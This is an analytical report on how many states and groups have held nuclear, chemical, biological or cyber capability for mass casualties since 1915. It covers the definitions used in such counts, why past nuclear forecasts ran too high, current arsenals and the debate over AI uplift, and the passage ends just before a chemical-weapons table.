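# How Many Actors Can Cause a Catastrophe: The Record Since 1915 and Forecasts for the AI Era

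## What counts as catastrophic capability, and who counts as holding it?

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon or capability to actors that did not have it before. Governments and scholars have studied it mainly for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which many states have built or tried to build since the First World War and a few private groups have also sought. Cyberattacks are now another way to do damage on a similar scale. Artificial intelligence (AI) could give many more people skills that only states used to have, or it could strengthen the few governments and companies that can afford the best systems.

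The number of actors counted as holding a catastrophic capability depends on the threshold used. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found that some 31 countries at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 launched one and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Choosing among these figures can make the spread of nuclear weapons look alarming or reassuring.

### Actors, and the stages on the way to a weapon

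An actor is a state, organisation, group or individual that can decide on its own to use a capability. The United States is an actor, and so was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese apocalyptic cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A missile crew is not, because it carries out someone else's decision. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan are harder to classify. Thousands of Soviet nuclear weapons were on their territory when the Soviet Union dissolved, and *Global Trends*, the opening chapter of the Carnegie Endowment's 2005 proliferation atlas *Deadly Arsenals*, lists all three among the countries that relinquished nuclear weapons. Under this definition, they held those weapons only if their new governments could have used them without Moscow.

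Pursuit means an active programme to build a weapon, whether or not it succeeds. According to Jo and Gartzke's (2006) *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, Sweden ran a nuclear programme from 1946 to 1969 and never produced a bomb. Possession means having a usable weapon, as South Africa did from 1979 until it dismantled its small arsenal about a decade later. Latency means having the technical means to build a weapon without having built one. Japan is the usual example. It has no bomb, but its civil nuclear industry could produce bomb material.

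The date of Pakistan's proliferation depends on how the word is defined. Pakistan began a weapons programme in 1972, and Jo and Gartzke treat it as a nuclear state from 1987. If proliferation means acquiring the weapon, their date applies. But Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, uses the term for pursuit as well as acquisition, which moves the date back to 1972.

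Latency is the most loosely defined of these ideas. Jo and Gartzke measure it by adding up seven yes-or-no indicators of resources and industry, including uranium deposits, nuclear engineers and electricity production. Other analysts ask only whether a country has a plant that can make bomb material. Published estimates of the number of latent nuclear states have ranged from five, when only countries with large fuel plants are counted, to as many as 69, when any civil nuclear programme is enough. Sagan (2010) called the search for a single measure a "quixotic goal" and urged scholars to study what happens politically when states cross particular technical thresholds.

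### Two thresholds

Counting actors also requires a threshold of harm. A mass-casualty capability is the ability to kill about 1,000 people or more in one attack or campaign, and a catastrophic capability is the ability to kill about 100,000 or more. Both thresholds are working conventions, since neither physics nor law sets a boundary at either number. Thresholds of 500 and 50,000 would also be defensible, but would produce a somewhat different list of actors.

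Past attacks show roughly where the lines fall. Most of the death tolls below come from Enemark's *Farewell to WMD* (2011), which criticizes the phrase "weapons of mass destruction". The combined figure for the two atomic bombings comes from Panofsky's *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'*, which makes a similar case.

| Attack | Deaths | 1,000 or more? | 100,000 or more? | Source |
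|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo subway, sarin, 1995 | 13 | No | No | Enemark |
| Halabja, chemical and conventional munitions, 1988 | Up to 5,000 | Yes | No | Enemark |
| Hiroshima, one nuclear bomb, 1945 | 68,000 | Yes | No | Enemark |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, two nuclear bombs, 1945 | About 250,000 | Yes | Yes | Panofsky |
| Tokyo, firebombing, one night in 1945 | About 100,000 | Yes | Yes, barely | Enemark |

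In the late 1980s, Iraq had chemical weapons and had used them to kill thousands of people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. South Africa had a secret arsenal of six nuclear bombs, which would kill about 400,000 people if each had the toll of Hiroshima. A count with a threshold of 1,000 deaths therefore includes both states. A threshold of 100,000 clearly includes South Africa but excludes Iraq, at least judging by what its chemical weapons did. The Hiroshima bomb alone falls short of the upper threshold on Enemark's figure, though estimates of its toll vary a good deal. But the count considers a state's whole arsenal, and even a modest nuclear arsenal exceeds both thresholds.

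Biological weapons are much harder to classify, because the recorded death tolls are small but the estimates of what an attack could do are enormous. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and an accidental release from a Soviet military facility in 1979 killed around 70. In 1993 the US Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body to Congress, compared single missile attacks on a city like Washington. It put the deaths from sarin at 60 to 200, from anthrax at 30,000 to 100,000, from a Hiroshima-size bomb at 23,000 to 80,000 and from a one-megaton hydrogen bomb at 570,000 to 1.9 million. With more efficient delivery, its range for anthrax rose to between 130,000 and three million. The office described its assumptions as "somewhat arbitrary", and Enemark complains that officials and academics usually leave out this caveat when they cite the figures. Whether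 a state with a biological arsenal holds a catastrophic capability therefore depends on a model that no attack has tested, so a count of the actors with such a capability should be given as a range.

The thresholds sort the holders of nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber capabilities by what they could do, but they do not separate those capabilities from every other means of killing. As the firebombing of Tokyo suggests, a rule based on deaths alone would include any state with a large enough bomber force.

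### "Weapons of mass destruction" as a unit

Many official lists count the states that have "weapons of mass destruction", which is simpler, but the meaning of the phrase has drifted. A United Nations commission on conventional armaments first defined it formally in 1948, to mark off what lay outside its mandate. The definition covered atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus anything developed later with comparable effects. A 2006 survey by the American analyst Seth Carus found more than 40 definitions. US criminal law words the term so broadly that Timothy McVeigh was convicted of using a weapon of mass destruction for blowing up a federal building in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb, and Richard Reid pleaded guilty to attempting to use one for trying to set off a bomb in his shoe. *Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) calls the phrase a "floating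 signifier" and gives the US government's classification of the drug fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction as a recent example.

Even in its narrow sense of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, "weapons of mass destruction" is a poor category for counting who can cause a catastrophe. Panofsky put the lethality of chemical weapons, weight for weight, "lower by many orders of magnitude" than that of nuclear ones. In the 1993 estimates, the hydrogen bomb kills nearly 10,000 times as many people as the sarin missile. Armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, but only two or three per cent of the soldiers gassed on the Western Front died of it. A list that counts a state with a store of mustard gas and a state with hydrogen bombs as one holder each treats very different capabilities as equal, and a fall in the number of chemical arsenals could hide a rise in the number of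 nuclear ones.

*Global Trends* dropped the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" because its use about Iraq before the 2003 war had combined two fears of very different weight. Iraq might still have had leftover anthrax shells, but it very probably had no nuclear bomb. Syria at the time almost certainly had chemical weapons and certainly had no nuclear bomb, yet the same label covered both claims. The phrase will not disappear, because several treaties use it to define legal duties and lawyers need it, but a count of actors needs a separate series for each type of weapon.

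### Capability, intent and use

Counting the actors that could cause a catastrophe doesn't show how many are likely to. Only one state has used nuclear weapons in war, though several others have had them for decades. Some states have held back even from building them. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but, according to Jo and Gartzke, then held back and did not have weapon components ready for quick assembly until 1988.

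Private groups and individuals who want to cause a catastrophe usually lack the capability. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) examined groups that wanted to destroy humanity or civilisation and found that their ambition had "vastly outweighed their capability". The paper argues that among eight billion people, a handful will almost certainly want to end the world, but one person acting alone is much less likely to succeed than several working together, and several people will rarely agree on such an aim unless they share an unusual ideology. The need to cooperate therefore stops many would-be attackers. A technology that let one person do the work of a team would make this obstacle weaker, even if nobody's motives changed. How the probability of an attack depends on the number of capable actors is a separate calculation.

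Intent is also harder to observe than capability. The political scientist Alex Bollfrass points out in Good Authority that analysts can estimate a country's ability from its technologies and materials, but even its leaders may not know whether they want the weapon or how quickly.

### Counting what governments hide

Most of these programmes were secret, so a count of who had them can be too high or too low. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), recounts that the Soviet Union was starting a massive expansion of its programme when it signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992 that the work had continued. A count made in 1980 that assumed the Soviet Union was complying with the treaty would have left out the largest biological weapons programme in history.

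Iraq is an example of the opposite mistake. After the 2003 invasion, a presidential commission concluded that American intelligence had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraqi weapons, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*. Inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its capacity to make nuclear weapons after 1991. Yet Jo and Gartzke's codebook, dated three years after the invasion, still lists an Iraqi nuclear weapons programme from 1973 to 2002. A scholar who uses those dates counts about a decade of pursuit that probably never took place.

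Iraq was unusual, at least for nuclear weapons. Bollfrass compared Cold War estimates by American, British, and East and West German intelligence, and found that the American and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, while about half of the German ones were wrong. Since the 1960s underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates, which suggests that contemporary records are more likely to understate a programme than to exaggerate it. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller, 2021) examined close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. Nearly 80 per cent of the testable ones proved correct, but those from the late 1950s were highly inaccurate. Biological programmes are harder to assess, because some of the work can be done in small facilities with legitimate uses. *A century of biological-weapons programs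 (1915–2015)* (Carus, 2017) could say only that 23 states "had, probably had, or possibly had" one.

Researchers would still have to make coding decisions even if every archive were open. Jo and Gartzke date the start of a programme to the year when a country's highest decision-maker authorised it. For states that hid their programmes, they often have no such date, so they use the year in which nuclear activity noticeably increased. They make Israel a nuclear state in 1966, when it had the components ready to assemble, but note that the historian Avner Cohen dates its first device to 1967. Their entry for Yugoslavia has 1948 in the heading and 1953 in the text. They leave out Libya, which gave up a nuclear programme in 2003, but cite a rival list by the analyst Ariel Levite that includes Libya along with Canada, Italy, Switzerland and others. Even for Bleek's careful chronology, one publisher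 announced 17 weapons programmes, while the other's page for Bleek has 16.

Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complained that researchers seldom rerun their analyses with alternative dates. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that recoding or adding a few events can change a study's substantive findings. Only ten states have ever acquired the bomb, so one disputed case changes the total by a tenth. Trends over decades are therefore more reliable than the figure for any single year.

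### Owning a weapon, being able to build one, and having help

A state with a stockpile owns a weapon, and a state with no stockpile but with the materials, facilities and skilled people could build one. Claims about AI add a third case, in which a person has a tool, such as a language model that answers questions about biology, but may have nothing else that a weapon requires.

How much the tool helps that person depends on what they lacked. Nuclear weapons require fissile material and substantial infrastructure, which advice cannot supply. *Global Trends* observed in 2005 that most medical laboratories could make the agents for biological weapons, but that turning them into effective weapons was very difficult. Part of the difficulty is acquiring knowledge that a model might convey in words, and part is acquiring tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and cannot easily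 write down. The quantity to measure is uplift, which is how much AI improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other resources available.

Arnold and Mauroni object to the assumption that anyone with access to a large language model can become a bioterrorist. They allow that the concern may be valid, but want a proper threat assessment before it diverts attention from the weapons that states already have and use. Their demand for evidence is fair, although a short record of incidents is weak evidence about a technology that keeps changing. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe the deskilling that worries the other side, in which advances in biotechnology reduce the education and experience needed to engineer a microorganism. They report that experts disagree about how much this helps terrorists. Neither position justifies counting every user of an AI model as a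 holder of catastrophic capability.

Cyberattacks fit the distinction least well. Software that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems can also carry out the attack, so an actor with access to it may already have most of the weapon.

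## How far did nuclear weapons spread, and how far were they expected to?

Nuclear weapons are the easiest of these capabilities to count because bomb material comes from large plants, nuclear tests are hard to hide, and governments have watched one another's programmes since the 1940s. Ten states have built nuclear weapons since 1945, and nine have them in 2026. For most of that period, officials and scholars expected many more states to acquire them.

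### The count since 1945

The table dates most states from their first nuclear test. It dates Israel, South Africa, Pakistan and India from the year in which scholars judge that each had a usable weapon, because each either has no known test or first tested at a different time. Russia replaces the Soviet Union after 1991.

| Year | What changed | States with usable weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | 1 |
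| 1949 | Soviet Union | 2 |
| 1952 | United Kingdom | 3 |
| 1960 | France | 4 |
| 1964 | China | 5 |
| 1966 | Israel (1967 on some accounts) | 6 |
| 1979 | South Africa | 7 |
| 1987 | Pakistan | 8 |
| 1988 | India (first test in 1974) | 9 |
| 1991 | South Africa has dismantled its weapons | 8 |
| 2006 | North Korea | 9 |
| 2026 | No change | 9 |

The number of nuclear-armed states rose from one to nine in 43 years and has not exceeded nine in the 38 years since. North Korea's acquisition of nuclear weapons only offset South Africa's decision to give them up. India's date is the most open to dispute, but counting India from its 1974 test only makes some of the increases earlier and leaves the peak at nine.

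South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. President F. W. de Klerk announced in March 1993 that the country had dismantled its six bombs. *The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) dates the dismantling to 1990 and 1991, while Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* (an extract from an essay in the magazine Asterisk) dates it to 1989. Nelson Mandela's government, which took office in 1994, kept to the decision.

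The table leaves out Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had Soviet weapons on their territory, because it is doubtful that they could have fired them without Moscow. Including them would change the curve a good deal. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine and Kazakhstan had the third- and fourth-largest arsenals in the world by number of warheads. All three states agreed in the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992 to send the weapons to Russia, and had done so by 1996. Pelopidas includes them and finds ten nuclear states in 1991 and six in 1996, or eleven and seven with India. Adding Pakistan, which had weapons by then but had not tested one, would make the totals twelve and eight. South Africa had probably finished dismantling its bombs before the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, so the states in the 1991 totals may never all have had weapons at the same time. Even if the three former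 Soviet republics are not counted as nuclear states, their new governments could have tried to keep a large arsenal and chose to give it up.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that nine states had 12,187 nuclear warheads between them in January 2026. The nine were the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. About 9,745 of the warheads were in military stockpiles for possible use. The states had deployed about 4,012 with missiles and aircraft, and kept between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert.

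The number of nuclear-armed states has stayed flat, but their arsenals differ greatly in size and are still changing. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces*, the SIPRI yearbook chapter behind these estimates, that the United States and Russia own almost 86 per cent of all warheads, leaving about 1,700 for the other seven states. China's arsenal grew from around 600 warheads to around 620 in the year to January 2026. The world total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 over the year, partly because Kristensen and Korda revised their estimate for Russia. Such estimates are also becoming harder to check, because New START, the last treaty under which Washington and Moscow declared their deployed forces, expired in February 2026 and has not been replaced.

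### Exploring, being able to build, and building

Far more states have considered a bomb, or could have built one, than have ever had one. Bleek's series, the widest, lists 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme. Published figures for how many went on to launch one are 16 and 17. The lower figure is slightly better supported, because Gudbergsdottir's news story for the Middlebury Institute, where Bleek teaches, takes it from the paper's introduction. On either figure, about three in five of the countries that launched a programme ended up with a deliverable weapon, compared with about a third of all those that at least explored one. Launching a programme has therefore been a fairly strong warning sign, and a stronger one than exploration.

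A second dataset, from Fuhrmann and Tkach's *Almost nuclear* (2015), covers nuclear latency, the capacity to make nuclear bombs. It also lists 31 countries, all of which developed this capacity between 1939 and 2012. Ten of them acquired weapons.

| What is counted | Number of states | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored a weapons programme | 31 | Late 1930s to 2017 | Bleek |
| Launched a weapons programme | 16 or 17 | Late 1930s to 2017 | Bleek |
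| Had the capacity to build a weapon | 31 | 1939 to 2012 | Fuhrmann and Tkach |
| Acquired a weapon | 10 | 1945 to 2026 | Both |
| Have weapons now | 9 | January 2026 | SIPRI |

Both counts come to 31 by coincidence, and the two lists of states differ. Bleek counted states whose governments considered nuclear weapons, while Fuhrmann and Tkach counted states able to make the material for them. A government can consider a bomb long before it has a plant that could supply the material. The Netherlands has had a commercial uranium enrichment plant for decades but has never had a weapons programme. Only the ten states that acquired weapons must appear on both lists.

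Other scholars using other definitions get different totals. According to the full essay in Asterisk, about two dozen countries keep some latency as a hedge today. That figure is lower partly because it leaves out countries that once had the capacity and lost it. Published estimates range from five to 69, which suggests that the choice of indicator affects the total more than the date does. Pelopidas, using the most inclusive studies available in 2011, counted 39 states that had ever engaged in nuclear activities with a possible military use, about a fifth of United Nations members. Of those 39, 28 had given up.

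Pelopidas found that the number of states technically able to build nuclear weapons has grown much faster than the number that have them. Later weapons projects also failed more often than early ones, and those that succeeded took longer. Some governments may have preferred to stop short of building a bomb. Fuhrmann and Tkach report preliminary evidence that latent states, which have the technical ability but no bomb, are less likely to be targeted in military disputes. They would then get part of the benefit of a weapon without building one.

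### Forecasts from 1946 to 1963

The first American forecast of another country's bomb predicted it too late. In 1946 intelligence analysts expected a Soviet atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953, and by 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most likely date. They repeated this in a report issued in August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a Brookings Institution survey of American intelligence estimates and English-language scholarship, covers this episode and most of the forecasts that follow.

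After 1949, analysts called the question of which countries would get nuclear weapons next the "Nth country" problem. In June 1957 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, listed Canada, France and Sweden as countries that could produce weapons within ten years from their own resources. West Germany, or several European countries working together, might do so late in that period. The analysts expected Japan to start a programme but proceed slowly. They judged China, Israel and Australia to be furthest from a weapon, and thought each would need major foreign help to get even one within ten years.

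China tested a weapon seven years later, and Israel had one within about ten. Canada and Sweden never built one. The analysts were right that China and Israel would need help, but they seem to have underrated the chance that another government would provide it. The Soviet Union helped China, and France helped Israel.

The estimate of September 1960 was more specific, putting Sweden seven to eight years from a bomb, West Germany six to eight and a joint European effort three to six. It also gave a longer list of countries, including Italy, Norway, Switzerland and Canada, that had or would have the means to build a bomb but showed no interest in one. The same analysts correctly expected a Chinese test between 1962 and 1964. A 1962 estimate, however, suggested that Chinese technical problems and the loss of Soviet aid could delay the test by several years beyond 1963.

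Independent experts were more pessimistic. A 1960 study for the National Planning Association, an American research body, ranked countries by technical and industrial indicators and concluded that twelve could each produce two to four plutonium weapons within five years. Eight were in Europe (France, Italy, Belgium, Switzerland, Sweden, Czechoslovakia and the two Germanys), and the others were Canada, China, India and Japan. The study judged that another eight countries lacked technical manpower and six more lacked money. Of these 26 countries, France and China had the bomb by 1965, and India and South Africa acquired it later. Israel, which had a weapon by 1966 or 1967, was not on the list. Most of the countries on the list never started a weapons programme, though it may have been a sound measure of industrial capacity.

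Denis Healey, a British politician who later became defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. But the British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox judged that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 and was opposed to having one. In 1962 they predicted that Canada, Sweden, India and Israel would continue to go without nuclear weapons, and they were right about Canada and Sweden.

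President John F. Kennedy made the best-known forecast at a news conference on 21 March 1963, and later writers have often misreported it. The Medford Mail Tribune (1963), an Oregon newspaper, printed his words about two weeks later. Kennedy was "haunted by the feeling" that by 1970, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four, and by 1975 fifteen or twenty. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) also quotes a second answer, in which Kennedy said that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have such weapons in the 1970s.

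Kennedy's figures were totals that included the existing four nuclear powers, and 25 was the top of his range. He was also arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he was warning of what might happen if the talks failed. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) turned this into a prediction of about 25 nuclear-armed countries by the 1970s, and even Yusuf says Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 *new* ones. By the dates in the table above, there were six nuclear powers in 1970 and still six in 1975, or seven with India.

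### McNamara's eight countries

Kennedy had received a more detailed forecast a month earlier. In a memorandum of 12 February 1963, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told him that at least eight new nuclear powers might emerge within a decade. McNamara thought many more could follow, because the cost of producing the weapons would fall by a factor of two to five. He also rated how much each country wanted a bomb, which few forecasters of the time did. Yusuf records the countries he named and their ratings, so both can be compared with what happened.

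| Country | Motive, as McNamara rated it | Weapon by February 1973? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | High | Yes | Tested in 1964 |
| Israel | Moderate to high | Yes | Had a weapon by 1966 or 1967 |
| West Germany | Moderate | No | Never acquired one |
| India | Low or unclear | No | Tested in 1974, had weapons by 1988 |
| South Africa | Low or unclear | No | Acquired weapons in 1979, then dismantled them |
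| Sweden | Low or unclear | No | Ended its programme in 1969 |
| Japan | Low or unclear | No | Never acquired one |
| Australia | Low or unclear | No | Never acquired one |

Two of the eight countries acquired weapons within McNamara's decade, and two more did so later. McNamara's forecast of the number by 1973 was therefore four times too high, but it was much better as a list of countries to watch, since half of them eventually built a bomb.

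McNamara's ratings of motive did even better over the first ten years. Apart from France, which already had the bomb, he rated only China, Israel and Egypt (then called the United Arab Republic, and not one of his eight) above "moderate". China and Israel had weapons by 1967. A forecaster who ignored industrial capacity and counted only the countries with strong motives would have come close to the right number for 1973, but would have wrongly included Egypt. The ratings were a poor guide to the longer term. India and South Africa both built weapons after McNamara had judged their motives low or unclear, probably because their circumstances changed in ways nobody could have predicted from their politics in 1963.

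Kennedy passed on the number without the ratings. Yusuf thinks this omission heightened fears among independent experts, who heard that 15 or 20 countries might have the bomb but not how few of them appeared to want it. That June, the American intelligence estimate *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* repeated McNamara's forecast. It included an annex on what an operational nuclear force would cost a new nuclear power.

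### After the Chinese and Indian tests

The bomb China tested in October 1964 used enriched uranium, which surprised American analysts. They had expected a plutonium bomb, and in 1963 the CIA had thought that China's highly enriched uranium would be ready in 1966 at the earliest. Most forecasters had also expected nuclear weapons to spread in Europe. After China, a poor country, tested a bomb, they paid far more attention to the developing world.

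The National Intelligence Estimate of January 1966 dropped every developed country from its list of leading candidates. It named only India as able to build nuclear weapons within several years. Pakistan, South Africa and Egypt were more distant candidates and would need outside help. All but Egypt eventually acquired weapons. The estimate was less accurate about timing, since the analysts thought India could test in 1967 and it did not do so until 1974.

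Beaton, an optimist four years earlier, now suggested that eight more states could acquire the bomb between 1975 and 1985, and that there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995. Yusuf names 24 countries that Beaton expected to acquire it during those two decades, including Finland, Austria, Greece, Mexico and Indonesia. Only Pakistan and South Africa ever did. Eight states had nuclear weapons in 1995, though Beaton had allowed that arms control agreements might change the outcome.

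India's test renewed the alarm. In December 1975 the CIA listed ten countries with both the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. The agency thought policy could at best "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts". Pakistan and South Africa later built weapons, and the other eight have not. North Korea, which was not on the list, also built them.

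Many forecasters of the 1970s also expected chain reactions, in which one country's bomb would lead its neighbours to build their own. In 1977 the American analysts Lewis Dunn and William Overholt sketched five possible chains, one of which ran from Japan through the Philippines, Indonesia and Australia to West Germany, Italy and Spain. Nothing on that scale has happened. The closest case, the sequence from China to India to Pakistan, took 23 years.

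The fear returned in 2003, when investigators exposed the black market through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The next year, a United Nations panel warned of a coming "cascade of proliferation". North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and no other country has acquired nuclear weapons since. In 2009 Yusuf used the earlier record to forecast modest proliferation at most by 2020, with a nuclear world that could look much like the one in 2009. He was right, because the same nine states had nuclear weapons in both years.

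### Why the forecasts were too high

Yusuf's main explanation is that forecasters rarely separated a country's capacity to build a bomb from its desire to have one. He calculates that there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers by 2009 if every country that was once a leading suspect had built a bomb. Forecasters were most obviously wrong about Sweden, Japan and West Germany. Analysts had at some point treated each as almost certain to build weapons, apparently because each was so clearly able to.

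Most forecasters also had no real method. Apart from the National Planning Association's work, Yusuf found no public or academic study that explained the basis for its projections, and he regards Beaton's figure of 32 as little more than conjecture. Experts reacted strongly to recent events, growing more pessimistic after China's test, after India's test and after the discovery of Khan's network. The American list of leading candidates grew from one country in 1966 to ten in 1975, a period in which India set off a single nuclear explosion. The party in power in Washington made no visible difference to the estimates.

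In the forecasters' defence, Yusuf points out that every state that built a bomb had already appeared on somebody's list of suspects. This is weak evidence of skill because the lists were so long. A forecaster who names 26 countries will include some that go on to build a bomb, but also many that don't.

Intelligence agencies did better than independent experts, and they judged intentions better than totals. Miller found that American judgements of other countries' intentions were highly accurate. This is compatible with the story of constant error, because Miller scored judgements about one country at a time, and many countries did not want a bomb. The famous totals counted the countries that were able to build one. An agency could therefore be right about the intentions of Norway and Belgium and still give a president an alarming total that included both.

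Pelopidas traces the problem to the word "proliferation", which came from biology, where it describes cells multiplying by division and had long been associated with cancer. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied it to nuclear weapons in April 1961. Taken literally, the metaphor implies that weapons multiply on their own, whatever governments decide, and that one country's bomb produces the next. Both sides of the main academic debate shared this expectation. Pessimists feared the spread of the bomb, while Kenneth Waltz, the best-known optimist, thought a slow spread would make the world more stable. Both saw the history as a rise from zero in 1945 and treated any pause as a temporary departure from the trend.

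Pelopidas argues that this picture also leads experts to remember the countries that unexpectedly tested a bomb and forget the larger number that unexpectedly did without one. When South Africa announced that it had disarmed, American intelligence remained suspicious long after international inspectors had finished their work. When no nuclear weapons turned up in Iraq in 2003, some experts suggested that Iraq had moved them to Syria or buried them.

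Egypt is his best evidence against automatic chain reactions. It began a military nuclear programme in the 1950s, when its conventional forces were stronger than Israel's and few people knew of an Israeli programme. By the early 1970s Egypt had lost a war to Israel, the Israeli programme was better known, and Egypt had no clear Soviet promise of protection. It gave up its nuclear ambitions at about that time, though it should have sped up if each bomb leads to the next.

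The criticism fits the count of nuclear-armed states very well since 1988, because anyone who extended the trend from 1945 to 1988 would have expected about sixteen by now. It fits the first four decades less well. The number rose in every decade from the 1940s to the 1980s and never fell, so a forecaster in 1975 who assumed an upward trend was right about the direction but expected far too steep a rise. The sharp drop that Pelopidas finds in the 1990s also depends heavily on the three former Soviet republics. He himself warns against replacing one supposed law of history with another, in which nuclear weapons inevitably disappear.

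### Did the warnings defeat themselves?

A warning can prevent what it predicts by leading people to act, so the smaller number of nuclear states today does not necessarily mean the forecasters were wrong. The Taipei Times commentary makes this argument, attributing the gap between Kennedy's 25 and today's nine to the steps governments took to prevent proliferation.

The sequence of events gives it some support. Kennedy made his remarks while arguing for a test ban, and Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States signed a partial one that August. In November 1964, soon after the Chinese test, President Lyndon Johnson appointed the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation under Roswell Gilpatric. It reported in January 1965 that a major American effort had "promise of success in halting or retarding" the spread of nuclear weapons. Gard credits the report with laying the basis for American leadership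 in negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them.

The treaty was weak at first, and the Bunk extract compares it in those years to a white picket fence. France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all stayed out. Governments did much more to stop the spread of nuclear weapons after India's test. Exporting countries agreed in 1974 on a list of nuclear goods that they would sell only under international safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States renewed its security guarantees to allies that gave up the idea of building a bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. Membership of the treaty rose from 46 countries to 91 by 1975.

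The claim that policy defeated the forecast is plausible for the ten countries the CIA listed in 1975. Most of them had at least some interest in a weapon, and several had programmes that outside pressure could slow or stop. The claim is much less plausible for the long lists of the 1960s. As Yusuf notes, most of the countries on those lists never began a weapons programme, so new policies had no programmes to stop. American intelligence had already reported in 1960 that Italy, Norway, Belgium and the others were not interested. Their trust in American protection may explain why, but that protection dated from the founding of NATO in 1949, well before the alarm of 1963.

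A forecast that the bomb will spread cannot be proved wrong if its defenders also count the bomb's failure to spread as evidence that the warning worked. Kennedy at least stated his condition in advance, which Healey did not. To separate the effect of treaties and guarantees from a simple lack of interest, researchers who study the causes of proliferation would need to compare countries that had treaties and guarantees with countries that did not.

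### Iran, South Korea and Europe

Iran has been on lists of likely nuclear states for more than fifty years and still has no known weapon. Israel and the United States began attacking its nuclear facilities in June 2025. SIPRI's list of nuclear-armed states for January 2026 has the usual nine and does not include Iran.

It is harder to say whether Iran is still a latent state. Bombing can destroy buildings and the centrifuges that enrich uranium, but scientists' knowledge is much more difficult to remove, and stored material may survive. Iran's intentions were ambiguous even before the attacks. In *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues (2020) judged that Iran was then expanding its nuclear work largely to press Washington to return to the 2015 agreement that limited that work. An attack could persuade a government in that position to give up the option of a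 weapon or to build one as quickly as it can. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, said in June 2026 that influential people, including some world leaders, now recommend nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

South Korea was also on the CIA's list in 1975. After North Korea tested its first weapon in 2006, Yusuf saw no sign that South Korea or Japan would respond by building their own. The idea has since entered mainstream South Korean politics, and in January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said publicly that the country might have to build nuclear weapons if the threat from the North grew. Brewer and colleagues had identified South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as cases to watch, arguing that American allies were losing confidence in Washington's promises to defend them. South Korea has a large nuclear industry but no weapon, so for now the debate is about whether to move from latency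 to pursuit.

The discussion in Europe is partly about new national arsenals and partly about wider use of existing ones. Only a new arsenal would add to the number of nuclear-armed states. In March 2025, President Emmanuel Macron offered to discuss extending the protection of France's nuclear weapons to its European allies. Britain, which has its own nuclear weapons, announced in 2025 that it would buy twelve American F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement, under which allied aircraft could carry American nuclear bombs in a war. Kristensen and Korda expect the aircraft to begin this role in the early 2030s. They also report that Russia has been preparing sites for nuclear weapons in Belarus, which sent its Soviet warheads back to Russia in the 1990s. Hosting Russian weapons would not make Belarus a tenth nuclear-armed state as long as Russia controlled their use.

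## How did the number of states with chemical and biological weapons change?

More states have had chemical weapons than nuclear ones, but most of them gave the weapons up. The number of states with chemical weapons has fallen by more than half since the late 1980s, while the number with nuclear weapons has hardly changed. The trend in biological weapons programmes is less certain.

### Chemical weapons from 1915 to 1989

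Germany began using poison gas on a large scale in 1915, and France and Britain soon had their own programmes. *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) reports that many other industrial countries set up programmes between the wars, with technology and other help from the larger powers. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Libya in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. Poor Toulabi's dataset starts in 1946 because records of earlier programmes are poor.

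The table uses the dates in that dataset. The lower figure in each range counts only the states he could date. The higher figure adds the doubtful cases: China, India, Myanmar and South Korea for chemical weapons, and China for biological weapons.

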